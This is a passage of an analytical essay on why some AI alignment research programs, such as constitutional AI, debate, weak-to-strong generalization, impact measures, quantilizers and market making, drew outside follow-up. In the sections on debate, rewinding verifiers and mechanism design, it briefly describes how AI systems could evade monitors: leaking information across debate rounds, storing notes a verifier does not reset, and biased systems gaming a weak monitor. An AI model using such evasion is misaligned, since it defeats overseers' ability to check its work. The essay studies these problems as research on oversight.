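RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of human judgments. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, kept human judgments of which answers were helpful, but replaced those about harm with around ten principles in plain English. Training then had two stages. The first used critiques and revisions:

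1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request.
2. The model criticises its own answer, following a principle drawn at random from the list.
3. It rewrites the answer in light of the criticism, and may repeat the process with other principles.
4. Another model learns to imitate the final answers.

In one example, a user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The model then critiqued its answer, noting that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and revised the answer to advise against doing so.

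In the second stage, which Bai and colleagues called RLAIF, the model from the first stage writes two answers to each harmful request. An AI model, rather than a person, picks the one that better follows a principle. As in RLHF, a preference model learns from these choices and supplies the reward for further training.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harm. It was also less evasive, because it explained its objections where the earlier assistants had often just refused to engage.

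Constitutional AI did much less to solve the problem that debate and amplification address. Most people can see that advice on breaking into a neighbour's network is harmful, so the method mainly saved people work they could have done themselves. Bai and colleagues hoped that AI supervision would eventually cover tasks beyond human ability, as long as the supervising model kept pace with the one it supervised and was aligned with its designers' goals. They also warned that automating supervision could make decisions harder to see.

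Other developers quickly took up constitutional AI. In 2023 Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google tested AI feedback, mainly on summaries, and found that people liked the results about as much as those of RLHF. Google's first technical report on Gemini, in December 2023, described a recipe for safety training data that was loosely based on constitutional AI. A model revised answers and chose between them, using versions of Google's content policy as the constitution. By contrast, there is no documented case of a rival developer using a method from any of the four main programs to train a product.

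Google also invests in Anthropic. The employer test is hard to apply here because, with 51 originators, almost any large developer may have hired one of them.

### Is deliberative alignment a descendant?

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in December 2024, also starts from written rules. OpenAI showed a model its safety policies and had it reason about them before answering. A second model selected the good examples, and OpenAI trained on those with the policies removed from the prompt, so that the model learned to recall the rules. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning with an AI grader that had access to the policies.

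Shallow Review lists constitutional AI and deliberative alignment under one heading, as ways to instil written values in a model. Both rely on written rules and an AI judge. But a model trained with constitutional AI doesn't have to consult the rules when it answers, whereas deliberative alignment teaches the model to consult them.

OpenAI's paper on deliberative alignment compared the method with constitutional AI, so the researchers clearly knew about the earlier work. But OpenAI's own GPT-4 report of March 2023 had already described AI classifiers that graded answers against rubrics written by people. That report came out only three months after Anthropic's paper, and the work behind it may well have started before Anthropic's paper appeared. Deliberative alignment therefore seems to have drawn on both constitutional AI and OpenAI's own work, and it is weaker evidence of uptake than the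 Gemini report.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

In Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, OpenAI researchers pointed out that constitutional AI still begins with RLHF, and that it was unclear whether methods built on good human supervision would work for superhuman models. They studied the problem by analogy, with a weak model in place of the human supervisor:

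1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples.
2. Train a large model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the most that the student could achieve.

Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is

(student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60% and the large model trained on correct answers scores 80%. A student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap, for a PGR of 0.5. A student that scores 76% has a PGR of 0.8, and one that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0.

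On language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when supervised by a GPT-2-level model. Adding a training term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The results were much worse for predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, the task closest to RLHF. Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in products.

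They also acknowledged two weaknesses in the analogy. A future model will probably know a great deal about how people think, so it may imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated those of a small model. GPT-4's original training also included plenty of human-level work, which may have made its abilities unusually easy to bring out.

Outsiders could repeat OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment with any two models and no human participants. Theorists could also build on years of machine-learning research on training with unreliable labels. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) appeared five months after the OpenAI paper and drew heavily on that research.

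*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derived upper and lower limits on the student's errors. It concluded that the weak supervisor must generalise well and have confidence that matches its accuracy, and that too much training makes the student copy its supervisor's mistakes. For problems with numerical answers, it proved that under certain assumptions the student's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the amount they disagree. If the supervisor's average error is 10 and the two disagree by 3, the student's error is at most 7. Developers can measure the disagreement without knowing any correct answers, but they can't confirm the assumptions that way.

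Research continued elsewhere after OpenAI disbanded Leike's team, which was behind the original paper. Shallow Review's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) lists four papers, and none of the 12 originators wrote any of them:

- the MIT study of scaling laws, which also tested debate
- the paper by Hao Lang and two colleagues on using debate to help a weak supervisor
- a theoretical paper by Wei Yao and four colleagues
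- *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Shashwat Goel and eight colleagues, who found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

Goel's result counts against the approach, because a supervisor can't correct blind spots it shares with its student. The program is small, with an estimated 2 to 20 full-time equivalents, and two of the four papers could equally count as debate research. But unlike iterated amplification, it outlasted its original team.

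### Impact measures

An agent told to cross a room quickly may knock over a vase, because nothing in its reward function mentions vases. Listing everything an agent shouldn't break is hopeless, so impact measures charge it for changing the world at all. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the agent's reward at each step as

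r − β × d,

where r is the ordinary reward, d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and β sets the price of a change. Suppose breaking a vase or a few eggs costs 5 points. If a shortcut past the vase gains the agent 1 point and an omelette gains it 10, the agent will walk around the vase but still break the eggs.

Choosing the baseline is surprisingly hard, and two obvious choices lead to odd behaviour:

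- **The world at the start:** In a sushi restaurant, the agent may take a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible.
- **The world if the agent had never acted:** An agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back to be smashed.

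A better baseline is the world if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its latest action. The agent is then penalized for each change only once, when it makes the change, and has no reason to undo a rescue. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on a conveyor belt, the method also has to simulate what happens next.

The distance d must also be chosen carefully. Suppose a room has three vases, so the agent can initially reach eight combinations of broken and intact vases. After it breaks one vase it can reach only four, and after it breaks all three it can reach only one. A test of whether the agent can restore the baseline gives the maximum penalty of 1 whether it has broken one vase or three, so an agent that has broken one gets no further penalty for breaking the rest. Relative reachability measures the share of states that the agent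 has put out of reach, which is 4/8 for one vase and 7/8 for three.

Attainable utility preservation, by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, measures an action's impact using goals instead of states. It measures how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue each of a set of arbitrary goals, and penalises gains as well as losses. This discourages the agent from acquiring power it doesn't need.

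Two groups developed the two measures by building on each other's work. Turner, then at Oregon State University, built on the first version of the DeepMind paper. Krakovna and colleagues then adapted his team's baseline for their revised version and tested both measures in small grid worlds. With that baseline, both measures avoided all the bad behaviour Krakovna's team had tested for. This is an unusually clear case of outsiders taking up a proposal, since within about a year a university group had changed the method and its originators had used the change.

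Reinforcement learning researchers continued the work on side effects. *Appendices to the live agendas* mentions Sheila McIlraith's research, which her group at the University of Toronto extended to agents that consider what others will still be able to do. But the same list puts impact measures in its graveyard and says they turned into "power aversion", whose state it gives as unknown.

Language models may have made the original measures harder to apply. A grid world has a short list of states and an obvious way to do nothing. States and inaction are much harder to define for an AI agent that answers a company's email, where ignoring a message can do as much damage as replying.

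### Quantilizers

Impact measures change what an agent is rewarded for, while a quantilizer limits how hard it pursues the reward. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's proposal, gave the example of an AI system that is told to make money on the stock market and doesn't take into account whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts with a set of mostly safe actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks them by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, so q = 0.1 means the top 10%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, which a determined search for the "best" apple might find.

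The method guarantees that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original set. If 1 in 10,000 of a person's actions would cause a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one with each choice. With q = 0.001 the limit rises to 1 in 10, so a quantilizer that optimizes harder is also more dangerous. The risk also accumulates, and at 1 in 1,000 per choice, the chance of at least one disaster over 1,000 independent choices is about 63%.

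Quantilizers drew more work from outsiders than their place in the 2023 graveyard suggests. Tom Everitt, Krakovna and their co-authors used a quantilising agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) to limit the harm from false rewards, and thanked Taylor for her comments. Carey later published his own definition of a quantilizer. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gave another that needed no arbitrary rule for breaking ties.

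Later researchers more often treated quantilizers as a point of comparison. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* presents its approach as a complement that drops the utility function. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) also cites Taylor's paper.

Nobody seems to have found a good way to apply quantilizers to modern systems. In a comment thread on Forethought's newsletter, a supporter of risk-averse AI called them "a cool idea" but said that how to train one was an open problem. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expressed scepticism about limiting the amount of optimization in general, because this would make an agent worse at everything, not just at finding loopholes. It was more favourable to training agents with a short planning horizon, which had prevented some reward hacking in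 language models.

### Market making

In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger described market making as a relative of debate. One model, the market, predicts what a person will eventually say about a question. Another, the adversary, looks for the argument that would change this prediction the most.

Suppose the market gives a 30% chance that the person will answer yes. The adversary produces an argument that moves the prediction to 70%, and earns a reward for the 40-point shift. The market then predicts again with that argument as input. This repeats until the adversary's arguments barely change the prediction. The person then reads all the arguments and gives an answer, which is used to train the market. After training, the developer discards the adversary and keeps the market, which should now predict what people would think if they had heard every relevant argument.

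The adversary must optimize only for its next move. Otherwise it could release information in tiny pieces and collect a reward for each. Hubinger saw this requirement as an advantage because he thought it would be easier to check that a model plans only one step ahead than that it doesn't plan beyond a whole debate.

One commenter doubted that market making could compete with debate, because a person who reads ten arguments in market making learns only what those ten contain, while ten statements in debate can stand for a much larger tree of arguments. Another worry was that people may stop changing their minds even when the answer they have reached is wrong.

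Hubinger thought experiments would be highly valuable, but they were slow to arrive. Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022 that neither debate nor market making had been shown to work empirically. Debate experiments multiplied over the next two years, while market making mostly received mentions, such as a short description in the survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023). In 2024 Cameron Holmes built a small version of market making for an online course. His *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* showed that open models could play both roles, but he had not yet implemented the training.

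*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) seems to report the first larger test. It used the same language model as market and adversary for up to ten rounds and compared the model's last answer with its first. Accuracy rose in 33 of 35 tests with Qwen models, but in only 25 of 45 with GPT and Llama models.

These results say little about oversight. Gho and colleagues prompted the models without training them, no person took part, and the market was never weaker than the adversary. They also didn't check whether the model would have improved as much by simply using the extra computation to think again. The experiment has more in common with multi-agent debate than with Hubinger's proposal. (Its reference list even credits his post to Holmes, so a search for citations of Hubinger could miss it.)

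Researchers at the University of Warwick have engaged more closely with the theory. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) proposed judging every oversight method by how much more it rewards an AI system for arguing the truth than for arguing a falsehood. They listed market making as a candidate but tested only debate and some simpler methods.

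A year later, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, extended market making beyond yes-or-no forecasts, an extension Hubinger had also sketched. They showed why paying for information is difficult even when the buyer can inspect it first. Suppose a buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. A seller's claim would raise this to 40% on its own, but only to 20% with its full context. If the event happens, then under a standard scoring rule the claim alone is worth log(0.4/0.1), while the claim with its context is worth half that, log(0.2/0.1), so the seller does better by leaving out the context.

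Their remedy lets a buyer pay for more information about the information being sold, much as a reader might consult a fact-checker. They built a working server for such a market, but described their method for training AI systems as still imperfect. Neither appears to have worked with Hubinger, who proposed market making six years earlier, so this is probably the best example of independent follow-up on his proposal.

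## What best explains why some programs spread and others did not?

No single explanation fits all nine programs. Academics mostly took up proposals that they could test with few resources, or that raised a problem their discipline already studied. Companies took up methods that fitted the way they already trained models. People who changed jobs kept some programs going. Grant money mostly came too late to explain the differences.

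### The programs compared

The table rates each program on five possible explanations and gives the result. The ratings are judgments, and a question mark means the evidence is thin. "None known" means only that there is no clear public record.

| Program | Formal fit with an existing discipline | Cost of a first experiment | People who carried it elsewhere | Dedicated funding | Fit with current training | Independent follow-up |
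|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance games | Strong (game theory) | Almost nothing for the off-switch game, high for training | Hadfield-Menell, Fernández Fisac | None known | Weak | Several papers, mostly on the off switch |
| Debate | Strong (complexity theory) | Low once language models could argue | Irving | Part of two grant programmes | Fair (?) | Several tests and some theory |
| Iterated amplification | Weak (?) | High | None known | None known | Partial (?) | None confirmed |
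| Recursive reward modelling | Weak | High, but lower for one round of critiques | Leike | Part of one grant programme (?) | Good for one round | One near case (?) |
| Constitutional AI | None | Moderate | Unknown | None known | Strong | Google's safety training (?) |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Strong (learning from unreliable labels) | Low | Unknown | Named topic of one grant programme | Fair (?) | Several papers |
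| Impact measures | Fair (reinforcement learning) | Low | Unknown | None known | Weak | Some, including a Toronto group |
| Quantilizers | Fair (decision theory) | Low | None known | None known | Weak | A few papers (?) |
| Market making | Fair (?) (economics of information) | Low for a toy version | None known | None known | Untested | One theory paper (?) |

### Problems that specialists already knew

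Cryptographers have spent decades studying how a weak verifier can check the work of a powerful but untrusted prover. Debate was meant to solve a similar problem, so they could start working on it without first learning much about AI safety.

In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi took up the problem that debate is meant to solve, but looked for a way to check a single AI system. They objected that debate needs two systems of equal ability, one of them truthful. All three list only MIT as their employer, and no originator of debate works there, so the paper counts as independent follow-up.

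Their main method applies to tasks whose result would survive a few mistakes. Suppose that checking a long contract takes 10,000 small human judgments, and the verdict would stay the same if up to 100 of them were wrong. An AI system supplies all 10,000 judgments and a verdict. If the verdict is wrong but follows correctly from those judgments, more than 100 of them must be false. A person who rechecks 300 at random would miss all the false ones with a probability of at most

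0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

The same 300 checks would be enough for a million judgments, as long as errors in 1% of them wouldn't change the verdict. The rest of the protocol makes the AI system prove that it asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly. But the method can't help with a contract that one bad clause would ruin, because a random check would probably miss that clause.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, made oversight more efficient by rewinding the model, which can't be done with a human witness. The verifier saves a copy of the model's state, asks one question, then restores the saved state and asks another. The model can't adjust its second answer to fit the first, because the restored state has no record of the first question. This fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't also restore.

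Other specialists have worked on debate itself. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* offers a protocol for the same stable problems as prover-estimator debate, but with guarantees that hold in the worst case instead of on average. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, by three researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, shows that a debater can slant each report too slightly to affect the verdict, yet leak information that adds up from round to round. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that theorists should make learning central, since earlier results mainly concern what a judge could verify in principle.

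Formal fit therefore explains much of the theoretical follow-up on debate, assistance games and weak-to-strong generalization. Constitutional AI is the clearest exception, because it gave theorists nothing to prove but still reached a rival company's products faster than any of the others. The MIT papers show that formal fit also doesn't ensure that specialists keep the original design.

### Cheap first experiments

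Debate was awkward to test in 2018, when language models couldn't argue well. By 2024, researchers could run thousands of debates between existing models without training anything.

In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker argues that an idea can win by luck, because it suits the hardware and software available at the time, even if it is no better than its rivals. Debate needed two systems that could argue in ordinary language, and companies built such systems for other reasons. Amplification benefited less from them because it also needed several rounds of training and people to split up questions.

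If this explanation is right, tests of debate should have become more common once capable models existed, even though the proposal hadn't changed. They did, but alignment research as a whole was also growing, so the increase alone is weak evidence. Market making can run on the same models as debate but has hardly been tested. Quantilizers are also easy to try in a small simulation but attracted only a few papers, so being easy to test seems to allow follow-up work but not to make it likely.

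Debate may also have benefited from its early lead. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls debate the leading protocol of its kind, but proposes replacing it on the grounds that a lying debater can win by being more convincing. Its alternative is a form of mediation in which the models work through their disagreement. Even a critical paper like this keeps debate under discussion, since anyone with a rival method has a reason to compare it with the best-known one.

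How easy an experiment is to run also affects which version of an idea people test. Hiding a story from the judge is an easy way to make the judge weaker than the debaters, and most of debate's good results come from experiments of this kind. The mediation paper instead uses three public sets of very hard questions and hides nothing from the judge. This setup is closer to the real problem and nearly as easy to run, so convenience alone doesn't explain why so many researchers hid the text.

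Guan and colleagues also reused part of debate's original experiment, with the judge from the 2018 digit game standing in for human judgment. In their largest test, their verifier queried the judge about 76 times, compared with the about 67 million queries a direct calculation would have needed, and took an eighth as long to run. The direct method was faster for calculations that needed fewer than about seven million queries.

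### People who carried the ideas

David Kaiser's *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005) is a history of Feynman diagrams, the line drawings physicists use to organise calculations about particles. Kaiser found that in the early years the diagrams spread mainly through personal contact. Young physicists learned them from someone who already used them, then took them to new departments. A published paper often wasn't enough to teach the skill.

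Assistance games partly fit this pattern, because Berkeley graduates took the idea to MIT and Princeton. But Benavoli's group in Dublin and Lugano had no visible tie to Berkeley and could work from published papers and a popular book. The off-switch game is simple, so it probably takes less of the unwritten skill that made Feynman diagrams hard to learn from print.

When an originator moves, research at the new employer may be the same person's work at a different address. What happens at the old employer afterwards is more informative:

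- **Debate:** DeepMind researchers kept publishing on it after Irving left, so the idea had spread to his colleagues. AISI is a newer case, and it isn't yet clear how much debate research will continue there now that Irving has moved to Resolution.
- **Iterated amplification:** There is no public sign that anyone at OpenAI continued the full program after Christiano left.
- **Weak-to-strong generalization:** Outside researchers kept working on it after OpenAI broke up the original team, with no obvious person carrying it to them.

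Leike's case is the strongest evidence that a program needs more than a well-placed advocate to spread. He took recursive reward modelling from DeepMind to OpenAI, where he managed a team with money and access to the best models. The team produced useful critic models but never published a test of the recursive part.

Training programmes also spread ideas. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years. Two of the lead authors on Khan's debate paper came through MATS. But MATS mentors work on many subjects, so the programme's growth doesn't explain why debate spread more widely than amplification.

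### Did money follow interest or create it?

Two large grant programmes covered some of these proposals. The first, OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, offered $10 million in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. OpenAI announced it in December 2023, the same month it published its weak-to-strong paper. A commenter on the forum thread *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* pointed out that at least half the money came from Schmidt's philanthropic organisation.

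Universities, non-profits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. At those sizes, $10 million would pay for between five and 100 grants. Graduate students could also get $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. OpenAI said applicants needed no experience in alignment, and it listed these topics among others:

- weak-to-strong generalization
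- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model
- scalable oversight, described as using AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems.

Leike, Burns and several researchers who wrote OpenAI's critique papers helped write the announcement, so the originators were trying to recruit outsiders to work on their own problems. The announcement named no recipients, which makes it hard to trace what the grants produced. The first theory paper on weak-to-strong generalization appeared five months later, probably too soon for a grant to have prompted it. Later papers may have benefited, but the idea and the money arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate.

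AISI launched the second programme, the Alignment Project, in summer 2025 with more than £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with the about $12 million that Open Philanthropy, then the area's largest charitable funder, had spent on technical alignment and oversight the year before. By February 2026, the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

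UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. Reviewers shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, at most 7.5% of the total. The winners came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and £27 million across 60 projects would average £450,000.

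Debate was prominent in the fund's plans. *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, a research agenda, states the team's aim to "conduct and fund" theory that addresses obfuscated arguments. On its *Computational Complexity Theory* page for applicants, UK AISI asks for both guarantees and impossibility results about scalable oversight. UK AISI also published comments from supporters, including Shlegeris, one of the originators of amplification.

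The known recipients have a much wider range of interests:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make the training of AI models more predictable.
- Three researchers at the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen are studying whether models can tell when someone is testing them.
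- Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, according to Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, are among four researchers in Canada with grants.

None of the available descriptions of these projects mentions debate, though they cover only a small part of the 60.

Two results had appeared by September 2026. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which acknowledges funding from the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is about a training method unrelated to debate.

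The other is closer to debate's original problem. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, used the economics of incentives to study how a weak AI monitor could control a stronger system. Suppose the right action is θ and the system takes action a. The person's payoff is −(a − θ)², so a bigger mistake costs disproportionately more. A system with bias b instead tries to maximise

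−(a − θ − b)².

If θ is 10 and b is 2, the system chooses 12, and the person loses 4 points. A monitor that could see this bias could cancel it by charging the system 4 points per unit of action, which would make 10 its best choice. The monitor may also be biased, but Bergemann and colleagues showed that a designer can still make it choose the right charge by carefully limiting the charges and rewards available to it, at least in this simple model.

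In this case, money seems to have drawn outsiders to the problem of weak supervisors but not to any of the four main programs. The economists thank Jacob Pfau, Irving's colleague and co-author, for helpful conversations, so they had some contact with debate's supporters, but they still chose the tools of economics.

Funding for debate mostly came after researchers had taken an interest in it. The main experiments appeared between 2022 and 2024, before the Alignment Project existed. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* also explains that its alignment questions focus on debate and scalable oversight because AISI's teams and their collaborators had focused on them.

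The fund may have influence beyond its grants. Both MIT papers quote AISI's view that a proof about oversight must still work when part of the task depends on something nobody can inspect, such as human judgment. AISI had told outsiders what a relevant result would look like, and the cryptographers tried to produce one.

The rise of interpretability offers some evidence that funders can create interest in a research program. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes it partly to the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and allied grant-makers, according to Transformer. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academics who study language models, joked in 2024 that students needed advisers, funders needed recipients and there was free pizza. These are only opinions, but they describe how money and student demand could matter more than an idea's merits.

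The Alignment Project may not last long enough to have this effect on debate. In February 2026 UK AISI promised another round that summer, but it later said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year. Smaller academic grants may replace it.

### Fit with how companies train models

Constitutional AI was easy for companies to adopt because it replaced the human raters in part of RLHF and left most of the process alone. A company could write a list of principles, have an AI model compare answers against it, and train a preference model on those comparisons. Critique models also fit easily into the existing process, since they help raters with the same task. Assistance games would require a simulated user and a new training objective. Debate is somewhere in between, because developers could reuse their training methods but would have to add an opponent and a judge.

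Fit with current training explains company adoption well but academic research poorly. Assistance games fit current training weakly, yet they have several independent followers in universities, where researchers don't have to ship products. Weak-to-strong generalization is the best counterexample in the other direction. It fits current training, since any company can train a large model on a smaller model's labels, but the OpenAI team behind it advised against using its methods in products because they didn't work reliably enough.

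Companies may also use more scalable oversight protocols than they disclose. Since about 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind have limited what their staff can publish, and a former OpenAI employee told Transformer that legal, policy and communications staff searched papers for anything unflattering. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reported a lack of documented production use, but this is therefore only weak evidence that companies don't use the protocols.

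### Why some researchers stayed away

Some researchers considered these programs and decided not to work on them. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, explained in a 2023 post why he wasn't working on debate or recursive reward modelling. Broadly, he expected that an AI system would need to pursue goals and plan for itself to make new discoveries. He therefore thought a debater capable of useful research would already be a dangerous agent, and he preferred to study how to give such an agent safe motives. Lower costs or more funding for debate would not answer this objection.

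The MIT cryptographers had a narrower objection and, unlike Byrnes, stayed close to the subject. They doubted that people could rely on one of two AI systems being truthful, since supervision matters most when people can trust neither. Shah left assistance games for different reasons, which mainly concerned whether the approach would work with deep learning.

Many academics dismissed alignment without getting to a technical objection. David Krueger, one of the originators of recursive reward modelling, told Transformer that until recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Saphra compared their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Alignment researchers also often posted on their own forums instead of publishing at conferences. When Krueger asked some of them why, one reason they gave was that they already worked with everyone they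 wanted to talk to.

This insularity helps explain why outside uptake was low overall. But it affected all four main programs, so it can't explain why debate gained more followers than amplification, especially since Christiano helped originate both.

### Did the better ideas simply win?

The simplest explanation is that researchers recognised the better proposals. Constitutional AI supports this, because its first paper showed a working assistant that people preferred to earlier ones. Impact measures partly support it, since the university and DeepMind groups borrowed what worked from each other.

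Proven success doesn't explain the early interest in debate, because the NYU group carried on after its first tests found no benefit. Later experiments went better, but nobody could have predicted that from the first results.

Multi-agent debate is a stronger counterexample, though it belongs to a different line of research. It became popular as a way to improve language models' test scores, but later studies found that simple voting often did as well or better. So a method can spread widely before researchers know whether it beats an obvious alternative.

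Hardly anyone has tested the full amplification method with people splitting up hard questions, so its lack of followers is weak evidence about its quality. It might be a bad idea, or a good one that was too expensive to try. A fair comparison would need results for each proposal on the same task and with a similar budget, from before it became popular or obscure, but no such results exist.

### What nine programs cannot establish

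Nine programs are too few to separate five explanations. Even if every rating in the table were a simple yes or no, the explanations could combine in 32 ways, and the programs can cover at most nine of them. Debate scores fairly well on all five, so we can't tell which advantage mattered most. The programs also aren't independent, because they share originators, employers and sometimes experiments.

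The choice of cases probably makes some explanations look stronger than they are. All nine proposals are still well enough known to appear in surveys, and the table leaves out proposals that were forgotten. If many of those also took few resources to test, ease of testing would look much less important. Hindsight may also have affected the ratings, since a program's fit with game theory is easier to see after game theorists have written about it.

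Funding is the only explanation that researchers could soon test better. The Alignment Project turned down 41 of its 101 shortlisted applicants, and researchers could compare what the funded and rejected applicants publish over the next few years. The comparison would be imperfect because reviewers presumably chose the stronger proposals. But if the rejected applicants do similar alignment work with other money, the grants probably created less interest than AISI hoped.
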